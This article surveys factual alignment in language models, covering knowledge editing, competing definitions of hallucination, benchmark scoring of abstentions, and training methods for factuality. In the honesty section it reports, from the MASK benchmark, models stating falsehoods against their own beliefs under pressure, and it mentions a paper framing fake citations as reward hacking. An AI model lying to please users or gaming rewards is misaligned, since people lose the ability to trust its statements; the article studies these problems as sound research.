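# Factual alignment of language models and the role of knowledge editing

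## Stored facts and three meanings of factual alignment

Factual alignment is the fit between what a language model states and the facts. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. Researchers use the term "factual alignment" in three senses. Some call a model factually aligned when its statements are true, others when its statements agree with one another, and others when people can update its stored knowledge as the world changes or errors are found. Knowledge editing, also called model editing, is a set of techniques for changing what a model says about chosen facts without retraining it from scratch. It is mainly used to keep models current, though its developers have generally wanted truth and consistency as well.

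### How a model stores a fact

Training starts with developers running a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. (Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of them.) The weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output for a given input. Developers don't enter facts individually. If the training text names Paris as the capital of France thousands of times, the weights come to favour "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and stored knowledge need mean no more than that. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?*, call such knowledge implicit, in contrast to explicit knowledge, which a model receives from outside.

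Next-word prediction favours a plausible continuation, whether or not it is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a model completing a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". Even if the training text never mentions his birthday, the model may supply a date because a date fits the sentence. They call plausible falsehoods stated with confidence hallucinations. When they asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion instead of answering "I don't know".

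After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Much of the field uses "alignment" without an adjective to mean this stage, but it does not guarantee that the model's answers are true. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* that it can reinforce hallucinations if the judges reward fluency and confidence over correctness.

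After training, a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them. The prompt, which varies from one use to the next, is the text the model receives before it answers: the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the developer's standing instructions. A fact in the prompt can shape the answer without changing the weights. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced an example from Anthropic's instructions for its model Claude Opus 5. The instructions include a notice that the company suspended access to two other Claude models on June 12, 2026 and restored it on July 1. Both events came after the model's training text ends, so Claude has this information "only from this notice". Web search also supplies facts through the prompt, by adding the pages it finds.

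The two kinds of knowledge can conflict when the weights favour one answer and the prompt supplies another. A model that keeps answering from its weights will then misreport a document that contradicts them. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) tested this by placing counterfactual statements in the prompt and asking questions that depended on them, and found that methods for making a model more factual can also make it less faithful to the prompt.

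A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026 for that model, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for its current line. However, a single date can mislead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff", though both fall in June 2026 for that model. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated the effective cutoffs of several models for particular resources, such as Wikipedia, and found that they often differed drastically from the dates the developers reported. This was partly because duplicate text had survived filtering, and partly because the age of the text in large web collections does not match the dates on their labels. The paper gives the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, when the model's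 version of the tax code dates from 2022.

To test or change a single fact, most researchers write it as a fact triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). The subject and relation form the question, which can be written as "Beyoncé's latest album is", and the object is the answer. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes an edit as (s, r, o → o\*), where o\* is the new object. The object of one triple can also be the subject of another, and *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds questions from chains of such triples. Changing one triple can therefore change the right answer to questions that don't mention its subject.

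### Three demands on one model

In March, Tomas Rey replaces Ada Lind as chief executive of Norvik, an imaginary company. This change can be written as the edit (Norvik, chief executive, Ada Lind → Tomas Rey). In April, somebody asks a language model who runs the company.

As a standard, accuracy requires the model to say Rey, because Rey runs Norvik. As a measurement, it is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, though researchers disagree about how a test should score "I don't know". Consistency requires that a model that says Rey also say that Rey works for Norvik and that Lind no longer runs it, and that it give the same name when the question is reworded. For knowledge to be updatable, developers should be able to deliberately change the model's answer from Lind to Rey, and the model should still say afterwards that Lind was in charge in January.

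That last condition is easy to miss because a plain triple has no date. *History Matters* (2023) describes an edit that failed it. The researchers used MEMIT, a method that directly changes a model's weights, to add a new president to the open model GPT-J. The edit added the new name but erased the model's knowledge of the former president. Most editing tests at the time checked whether the new fact had been added and whether unrelated facts were unchanged, so they could miss the loss of the earlier fact.

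A model can meet any one of these demands and fail another. Suppose Norvik's model has learned of the change and answers "Rey" to the direct question, but names Lind when a user asks for a full profile of the company. The direct answer is accurate, but the two answers are inconsistent. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports this behaviour in real models. Sixteen fairly small models answered the same 3,000 factual questions, once singly and once in groups of five as part of a longer request. Almost all the models did better on the single questions.

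Suppose the training text ends in February and the model has received no news since. Its answers are that Lind runs Norvik, that she works there, and that Rey does not hold the post. These answers agree perfectly, but in April they are out of date. The same experiment offers a rough counterpart. In nearly every model, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong for 73 to 78% of the facts. ul Islam and colleagues also computed a signed score, with +1 where both answers were right, −1 where both were wrong and 0 where only one was right. The average was negative for every model, between −0.01 and −0.51, so both answers were wrong more often than both were right. Matching in correctness is looser than ordinary consistency, though, since two different wrong dates count as a match.

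An updatable model can still be inaccurate or inconsistent. If an engineer enters a wrong name for Norvik's new chief executive, a successful edit makes the model repeat the error, because the editing method cannot check the claim. If the engineer enters the right name, the model may say Rey is chief executive but still say that Norvik's staff report to Lind. Hase and colleagues found in their experiments that edits generalize poorly to related facts. A model can also be accurate and consistent without being updatable. One that learned of Rey's appointment in training might answer every question about Norvik correctly today but give wrong answers once he leaves, if nobody has a reliable way to change the fact.

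### Factuality, hallucination and honesty

The Norvik case helps separate three ideas that are easily confused. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) defines factuality as the ability to generate content consistent with factual information and world knowledge. This definition compares content with the world, so "Lind" is a factual error from March onwards, whatever the reason for it.

Whether an outdated answer is also a hallucination depends on the definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025), a test suite for hallucination, calls output that departs from the training data an extrinsic hallucination and output that departs from the text in the prompt an intrinsic one. In the paper's example, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is false after the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens*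 does not count it as a hallucination. By the same reasoning, a model with a February cutoff does not hallucinate when it names Lind in April.

Sources differ on whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) includes such answers in a category called "outdatedness hallucination", and Kalai and colleagues' description of a hallucination as a plausible falsehood stated with confidence would cover them too. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023) treats hallucination and outdated information as separate topics within the wider problem of factuality. Two tests could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers, so readers who compare published rates need to know which definition each test used.

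Under the narrower definition, a hallucination can also be true. Bang and colleagues imagine a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. In the Norvik case, a user might paste in a press release from January and ask whom it names as chief executive. The answer "Rey" would be true of the company but would not match the press release.

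It is useful to keep these ideas apart because their remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but it won't name Norvik's chief executive any more often. To do that, it needs the news in its weights or its prompt. The narrow definition is also hard to apply to commercial models, because few people can inspect their training data.

A model is honest when it says what it believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) drew an early distinction between honesty and truthfulness. A perfectly truthful system would state only what is true about the world, which is close to impossible for a system that makes many statements. A system with false beliefs could still be perfectly honest if it reported them as it held them. For example, a model that has only ever encountered Lind as chief executive, and names Lind when asked, is honest but mistaken. If it believed Lind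 was in charge but said Rey because the user seemed to want that answer, it would be dishonest even though the answer was correct.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this. The researchers first gave a model a task that pressured it to say something false about a proposition, and recorded its statement. They then asked it neutral questions about the same proposition and, if its answer stayed the same across several questions, took that answer as its belief. A mismatch between statement and belief counted as a lie, while accuracy compared the belief with the truth. Accuracy in this sense is narrower than the share of all answers that are correct, because it excludes the statements made under pressure. Of the 30 models tested, all from early 2025 or before, none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively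 with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). A high score for factual knowledge is therefore poor evidence that a model will say what it believes.

The method assumes that a stable answer under neutral questioning counts as a belief, which philosophers and AI researchers dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious and regards honesty as operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Factuality can be tested without that insight, because a tester needs only the model's answer and the facts.

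### How published work uses the term

Recent papers mostly use "factuality alignment" to mean accuracy. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, apply the term to five training methods meant to reduce false statements. The original papers evaluated these methods differently. Three measured something like precision, the share of a model's claims that evidence supports; one gave credit for refusals, and one left refusals out of the calculation. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses the term for training that helps a model tell true statements from false ones in languages other than English, with English as the fixed reference. This training uses agreement between languages to improve accuracy, and the paper also counts the correct claims in biographies that the model writes.

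Ul Islam and colleagues use "factual alignment" to mean the match between a model's short and long answers. A model that gets every fact wrong in both formats would score 100% on their unsigned measure and zero on any measure of accuracy.

Research on knowledge editing has its own vocabulary for alignment. Zhang and colleagues write of aligning models with "ever-changing world knowledge", whether by changing the weights or by supplying information from outside sources. In *Learning to Edit* (2024), the "alignment phase" is a round of training in which the model sees an updated fact followed by a question and learns to apply the fact to the question. After this training, the model receives new facts from a stored memory through the prompt. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) has a chapter on aligning models "with knowledge editing", by which it means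 efficiently changing chosen answers without changing unrelated ones. According to Hase and colleagues, earlier work on editing aimed to add new knowledge while keeping the whole logically consistent, a goal that does not require the additions to be true.

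## Factual alignment as accuracy

Papers that use "factuality alignment" to mean accuracy usually measure it with questions whose answers are known. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and does not attempt those where it lacks confidence in its answer. These aims conflict because a model that attempts fewer questions will usually get fewer right. Much of the disagreement about how to measure accuracy is about how to weigh one aim against the other.

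### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Take a test on which a model gives c correct and i incorrect answers and abstains a times, where abstaining means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Three measures are in common use:

- accuracy = c / (c + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (i + a)

These formulas simplify the ones that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses for a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original formulas include a fourth class for partially correct answers, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8, which earn nothing in the net score but count in every denominator. The paper's hallucination rate covers any wrong answer, even one the model stated without confidence, so it is broader than the usual meaning of "hallucination".

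Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong and abstains on the other 45. Model A has the higher accuracy, 50% to 45%. On the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, A gets 0 and B gets 35.

The ranking depends on the penalty for errors. If each error subtracts L points, A scores 50 − 50L and B scores 45 − 10L, so B leads whenever L is greater than 1/8. Suppose the models know the same things and differ only in that A guesses on the 45 questions B declines. A's guesses then add 5 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which raises its score above B's only if L is less than 1/8.

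A rule for single questions follows in the same way. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, while abstaining scores 0. The model should therefore answer when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L).

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of success is worth making. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. At L = 1/8, the threshold is 1/9, which is the success rate of A's 45 extra guesses. If a model gives a 60% chance that Ada Lind is still chief executive of Norvik, it should name her under a penalty of 1 and abstain under a penalty of 3. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces this rule to Chow's 1970 work on optimal rejection.

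Models A and B have close counterparts in practice. OpenAI's 2025 web page *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, almost never abstained. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on about half the questions, and was right slightly less often than o4-mini and wrong about a third as often.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
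|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| B (invented) | 45% | 10% | 45% | 35 | 18% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |

A leaderboard that reported only the first column would rank o4-mini above its successor.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offered an explanation of why models guess. *Nature* published a later version in 2026. The first part of their argument is mathematical and concerns base models, which have only been pretrained. The second part concerns the incentives that act on a model after pretraining.

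The mathematical part compares generating statements with judging them. Take all the plausible statements a model might produce and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now set a test in which half the examples are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to say which are which. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can be turned into a judge for it: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. The result is a lower bound on how often the model generates errors:

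generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The bound follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to errors. The last two terms of the bound account for the rest. The term |V|/|E| covers the small probability that the rejected valid statements still have, and δ covers any surplus that the model puts on the statements the judge accepts.

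Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, which matters because a large δ would make the bound too loose to be useful. If a model gave the accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would improve its predictions of the training text, and training is a search for such improvements. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated when their stated chances of rain match how often it rains.

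The bound applies to questions about birthdays, for example. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so if a person's birthday never occurred in the training text, the judge cannot distinguish it from the other dates, and a calibrated base model will often generate a wrong one.

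How often a base model hallucinates on facts like birthdays depends on how many of them are missing from the training text, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate how much a sample has missed. A naturalist who has seen many species only once, for example, should expect to meet new ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The facts seen once need not be the ones the model gets wrong, because they are used only to estimate how many it never saw. The full theorem also subtracts a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This lowers the bound by 12 percentage points at a million examples and by 1.5 at a hundred million, so the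 20% figure applies only to very large training sets.

Many business facts are like this. If only one trade newsletter reported Tomas Rey's appointment, the fact appears once in the training text, and appointments at similar companies will have gone unreported.

The proof depends on the model matching the distribution of its training text, but not on how the model works inside or on its producing one word at a time. A program that answered questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor model of language. The paper therefore concludes that hallucination is unavoidable for well-trained base models, but not for the systems that developers build from them.

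Some of the other assumptions make the result stronger. For instance, the proof assumes that the training text has no errors, and a real corpus full of mistakes should lead to more errors. Other assumptions limit where the result applies. The theorem about facts seen once applies to facts with no learnable pattern, and it assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as the training text covers them. The argument also doesn't explain every error. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. The paper attributes this to a model poorly suited to the task, since a reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and counted one.

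### Why guessing survives later training

Later training teaches models to say "I don't know" to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge models discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, L is zero and abstaining can never be the best choice, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric could still score an abstention below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

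*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same about four older benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K). It notes that the incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess has a positive expected score.

Some testers deliberately encourage guessing. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a revised version of the OpenAI test. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, each question comes with a short prompt that discourages abstaining and describes the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for error. This is a sensible way to measure how much a model can recall, because caution then doesn't lower its score. But it doesn't show what the model will do when a user asks a question it cannot answer.

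Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help much, because the mainstream benchmarks would outweigh them. They propose changing the mainstream benchmarks so that each question states its own scoring rule, which the *Nature* article calls an open rubric. In the preprint, a model should answer only if it is more than t confident, since a mistake carries a penalty of t/(1 − t) points. In the *Nature* version, as Moon describes it, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. These are the same rule on different scales, and under both a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t. Because the prompt states the threshold, one model can in principle do well at every setting by abstaining more often as t rises.

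The *Nature* article tested the idea on SimpleQA. According to the notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the experiment put all 4,326 questions to four frontier models under different instructions about abstaining and graded the replies with SimpleQA's grading prompt. Moon reports that all four models abstained more often as the threshold t rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, every one of them scored lower than a model that abstained on every question. The answers they gave must therefore have been right less than 75% and less than 90% of the time respectively, so the models were still answering when they should have abstained.

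### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Moon repeated the exercise on smaller open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and separated the option of abstaining from the threshold, which the rubric combines. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", that rose to 91%. But with this instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. In the worst case, no fixed set of beliefs could justify a model's decisions on 40% of questions, for example because it abstained at a low threshold and then answered at a higher one.

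One possible explanation is that the models estimated poorly how likely their answers were to be correct. Moon tested this with a prompt that showed a model its earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Poor estimates were therefore not the only problem, at least for these models.

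Larger models do better, though how much better is uncertain. On a sample from SimpleQA Verified, none of Moon's four fully trained models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on 14,267 questions. Announcing a reward for abstaining lowered the share of their answers that were wrong, at every reward size tried. Adding guidance on when to abstain lowered it by a further 2 to 6 percentage points. Moon infers from these results that offering a reward for abstaining affects a model's behavior more than the size of the reward does.

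None of this refutes the proposal, which is mainly about what developers should reward. But it means a high abstention rate is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model may have reacted to the words "I abstain" without weighing anything.

### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination results from the architecture of language models and that better benchmarks therefore could not cure it. On this account, a model represents meaning by statistical association, without reference to the world, and has no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks grounding. Rewarding abstention would only teach the model another verbal pattern, which it would produce when the context resembled past examples rather than when it lacked the relevant knowledge.

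Kalai and colleagues also hold that errors arise from fitting a model to text. The stronger claim, that a model cannot tell when to abstain, fits the evidence less well. The preprint cites work showing that a model's internal activations carry signals about whether its answer is right. Disagreement among repeated answers is another such signal. If abstention had nothing to do with knowledge, a model that declined half the questions should lose about half its right answers. But on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and still got 22% right, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Because these are different models, the comparison only suggests that abstention is related to knowledge.

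*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the more modest criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination, a model's inability to retrieve the fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. This criticism seems right. Examining the benchmarks shows that they reward guessing. Experiments that vary the incentive while holding knowledge fixed are needed to show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from training towards those benchmarks, and how much would remain under better ones.

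### Reading a hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience is a test whose headline score penalises errors. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and another language model graded the replies. Models work without web search or other tools and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. In the first results, which Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8.

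Scores have risen a great deal since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page covers a harder version from October 2026, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads on both main measures, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has the next lowest, at 8%.

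The formula for the hallucination rate explains why the most accurate model does not also hallucinate least. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score together imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, since 79 − 12 = 67. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. As accuracy rises, the rate is based on fewer and harder questions.

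In an extreme case, a model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. Another that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and abstains on 81 has a rate of 10%, although it made almost twice as many errors. Wrong answers as a share of all questions, or of all answers given, are a better measure of how often a model gives users false information. The hallucination rate is better suited to a narrower question, such as whether a small model will send questions it can't answer to a search tool instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues recommend Claude 4.5 Haiku for this kind of work, despite its accuracy of only 16%, because its hallucination rate was 26%. In the same test, GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it answered about half of all the questions incorrectly.

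### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A profile of Norvik or a biography of its founder may contain thirty statements, most of them true, so it can't simply be marked right or wrong. Researchers instead split long answers into atomic claims, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and check each claim separately. Three methods established this approach. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) checked biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) uses a language model to search Google and judge the results. VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) extracts only verifiable claims.

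*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) describes a recent version in four stages. Given the sentence "Norvik makes pumps, and since March its chief executive has been Tomas Rey," the first stage splits it into a claim about pumps and a claim about Rey. The second rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "its" with "Norvik's". The third searches an outside source for passages relevant to each claim, and the fourth determines whether those passages support it.

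The simplest score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims made. Taken alone it favours saying very little, since an answer that consists of one safe sentence scores 100%. Wei and colleagues added a form of recall to offset this. They choose a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and define recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, with a ceiling of 1. F1@K combines the two:

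F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If no claim is supported, F1@K is 0. Three invented answers to a request for a profile of Norvik show that the choice of K can determine which answer scores highest.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@8 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Short profile | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
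| Long profile | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The short profile ranks first when K is 8, but the long one does when K is 20, even though ten of its claims lack support. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in each collection of answers, so the same answer could score differently depending on the other answers in the collection. The formula also shares a fault with the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. "I don't know" contains no supported claims, so it scores 0, the same as a page of invented claims. Comparing results across papers is harder still because, as Amatya and colleagues found, the papers don't all compute their scores in the same way.

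A claim can also be unsupported without being false, because the search may have found nothing. *FACTCORRECTOR* tries to distinguish the two cases. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and each passage starts with a probability that reflects how reliable its source is, for example 0.99. A language model then estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages support or contradict one another. The system then computes a final probability for each claim. It labels claims above 0.5 true, those below 0.5 false, and those still at 0.5 unverified.

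### Who settles the facts, and what an error costs

All of these scores depend on somebody's record of the truth. For short questions, that record is an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. Google produced SimpleQA Verified partly to correct those in the original SimpleQA. For long answers, the record is whatever the search returns. A checker that looks up Norvik in April may find the March announcement or an old company page that still names Lind, and its verdict on the claim "Rey runs Norvik" will depend on which it finds. The grader can also make mistakes. In a blind audit of 240 replies, the language model that Moon used as a grader agreed with the final labels 97% of the time, while a simple text-matching program agreed 84% of the time. Switching between these graders reversed the decision on two of the study's hypotheses.

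The measures also treat all errors alike. Naming a former chief executive as the current one is penalized as heavily as giving a wrong drug dose, whether the penalty is L points or one claim's worth of precision. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of an error, but that harm depends on the question and on who is asking, so they use thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but explicitly stated. No single accuracy score can therefore establish that a model is reliable enough for a given use. A hospital would choose a different value of L than a pub quiz organizer would, and perhaps a different model as a result.

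Tests of factual accuracy mostly exclude disputed and vague claims before scoring. Jackson and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer. For example, their system discarded an ambiguous question about how much copper a certain mine would produce at a given price. This makes grading manageable, but a high score then shows accuracy only on undisputed matters with short answers. Models also write that Norvik is a large company, or that Rey was a controversial choice, and a claim-by-claim checker must either leave out such sentences or force a verdict on them. A vague answer can even be the honest option. When a model has low confidence in the exact date of a birthday, it may still be able to say correctly that it falls in autumn, which may be all the user needs. A test that asks for a day and a month gives that answer no points but gives full marks to a lucky guess.

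## Training models to state fewer falsehoods

Developers can use a score for factual accuracy to train a model as well as to grade it. They do this after pretraining, first with supervised finetuning on example answers, then with preference training or reinforcement learning, which favours answers that a person, another model or a program scores highly. Most work on factuality changes only the examples or the score.

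### How true examples can increase hallucination

Finetuning a model on correct answers, the obvious way to make it more accurate, can make it less accurate if the answers contain facts that the model did not already store. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned such facts slowly and hallucinated more as they learned them.

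*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also found that training a model on more accurate text made it less accurate. The study used biographies written by Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. By FActScore, 39.1% of the claims in these biographies were correct, rising to 55.4% when a search system supplied relevant documents. A copy of the model finetuned on the document-based biographies scored only 35.7% when it wrote without documents, while a copy finetuned on the biographies written without documents scored 37.9%. Preference training that favoured the document-based biographies over the others lowered the score to 23.5%, with about 35 errors per biography, compared with 22 for the original model.

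A likely explanation is that finetuning teaches a manner of answering along with the facts. An example containing a detail the weights already favour strengthens an existing association. If the detail is new to the model, however, the model can match the example only by stating something specific without any basis, and this habit carries over to other questions. A model trained on many sentences like "Tomas Rey runs Norvik", about companies absent from its earlier training data, may learn to supply a name for any company.

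The finetuning gap in *FLAME* is only 2.2 points, on one small model. The preference result is much larger, but the preferred and rejected texts came from different sources, so the model may also have learned differences unrelated to truth. Later results are consistent with these. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. On 300 SimpleQA questions, the trained model's abstentions fell from 20% to 8%. For every hundred questions, it gave about two more right answers and ten more wrong ones.

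### Preferring the more factual answer

The remedy in *FLAME* is to train the model on its own knowledge. The model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. It learns from human answers to the non-factual instructions and from its own answers to the factual ones. It then writes several more answers to each factual instruction, and a checker scores them for precision. The highest and lowest scorers form a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. In the published results for a 70-billion-parameter model, biographies scored 5.6 points higher than after the same training without the factual steps. On ordinary instructions,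 a judge model preferred the new model's answers 51.2% of the time, so the gain did not seem to reduce helpfulness.

FactAlign, which Huang and Chen published in 2024, labels answers individually instead of ranking them in pairs. According to Amatya and colleagues, an answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. FactAlign also labels individual sentences, and its developers collect new answers from the model during training.

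F-DPO, the method of Chaduvula and colleagues, repairs ordinary preference data, in which the preferred answer may be a confident falsehood. GPT-4o-mini labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one factual, the two swap places. Standard DPO then works on the margin

m = log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − log(π₀(chosen)/π₀(rejected)),

where π is an answer's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the starting model. DPO pushes m upwards, with less force as m grows. For pairs that set a factual answer against a hallucinated one, F-DPO replaces m with m − λ, so that training keeps pushing until the gap is wider.

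F-DPO cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42% to 8%, but Gemma-2-2B's rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, though ordinary DPO raised it further, to 14.2%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored these results, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provides a check that doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's scoring. On one of its multiple-choice measures, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50% to 58.5%.

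### Rewards for supported claims

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a reward formula scores them. The usual algorithm here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for long answers. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO. An answer that breaks the required layout gets −1, and any other answer gets

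reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. The value of w is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The F/(T + 1) term rewards precision, the logarithm rewards detail at a diminishing rate, and μw rewards relevance and general quality.

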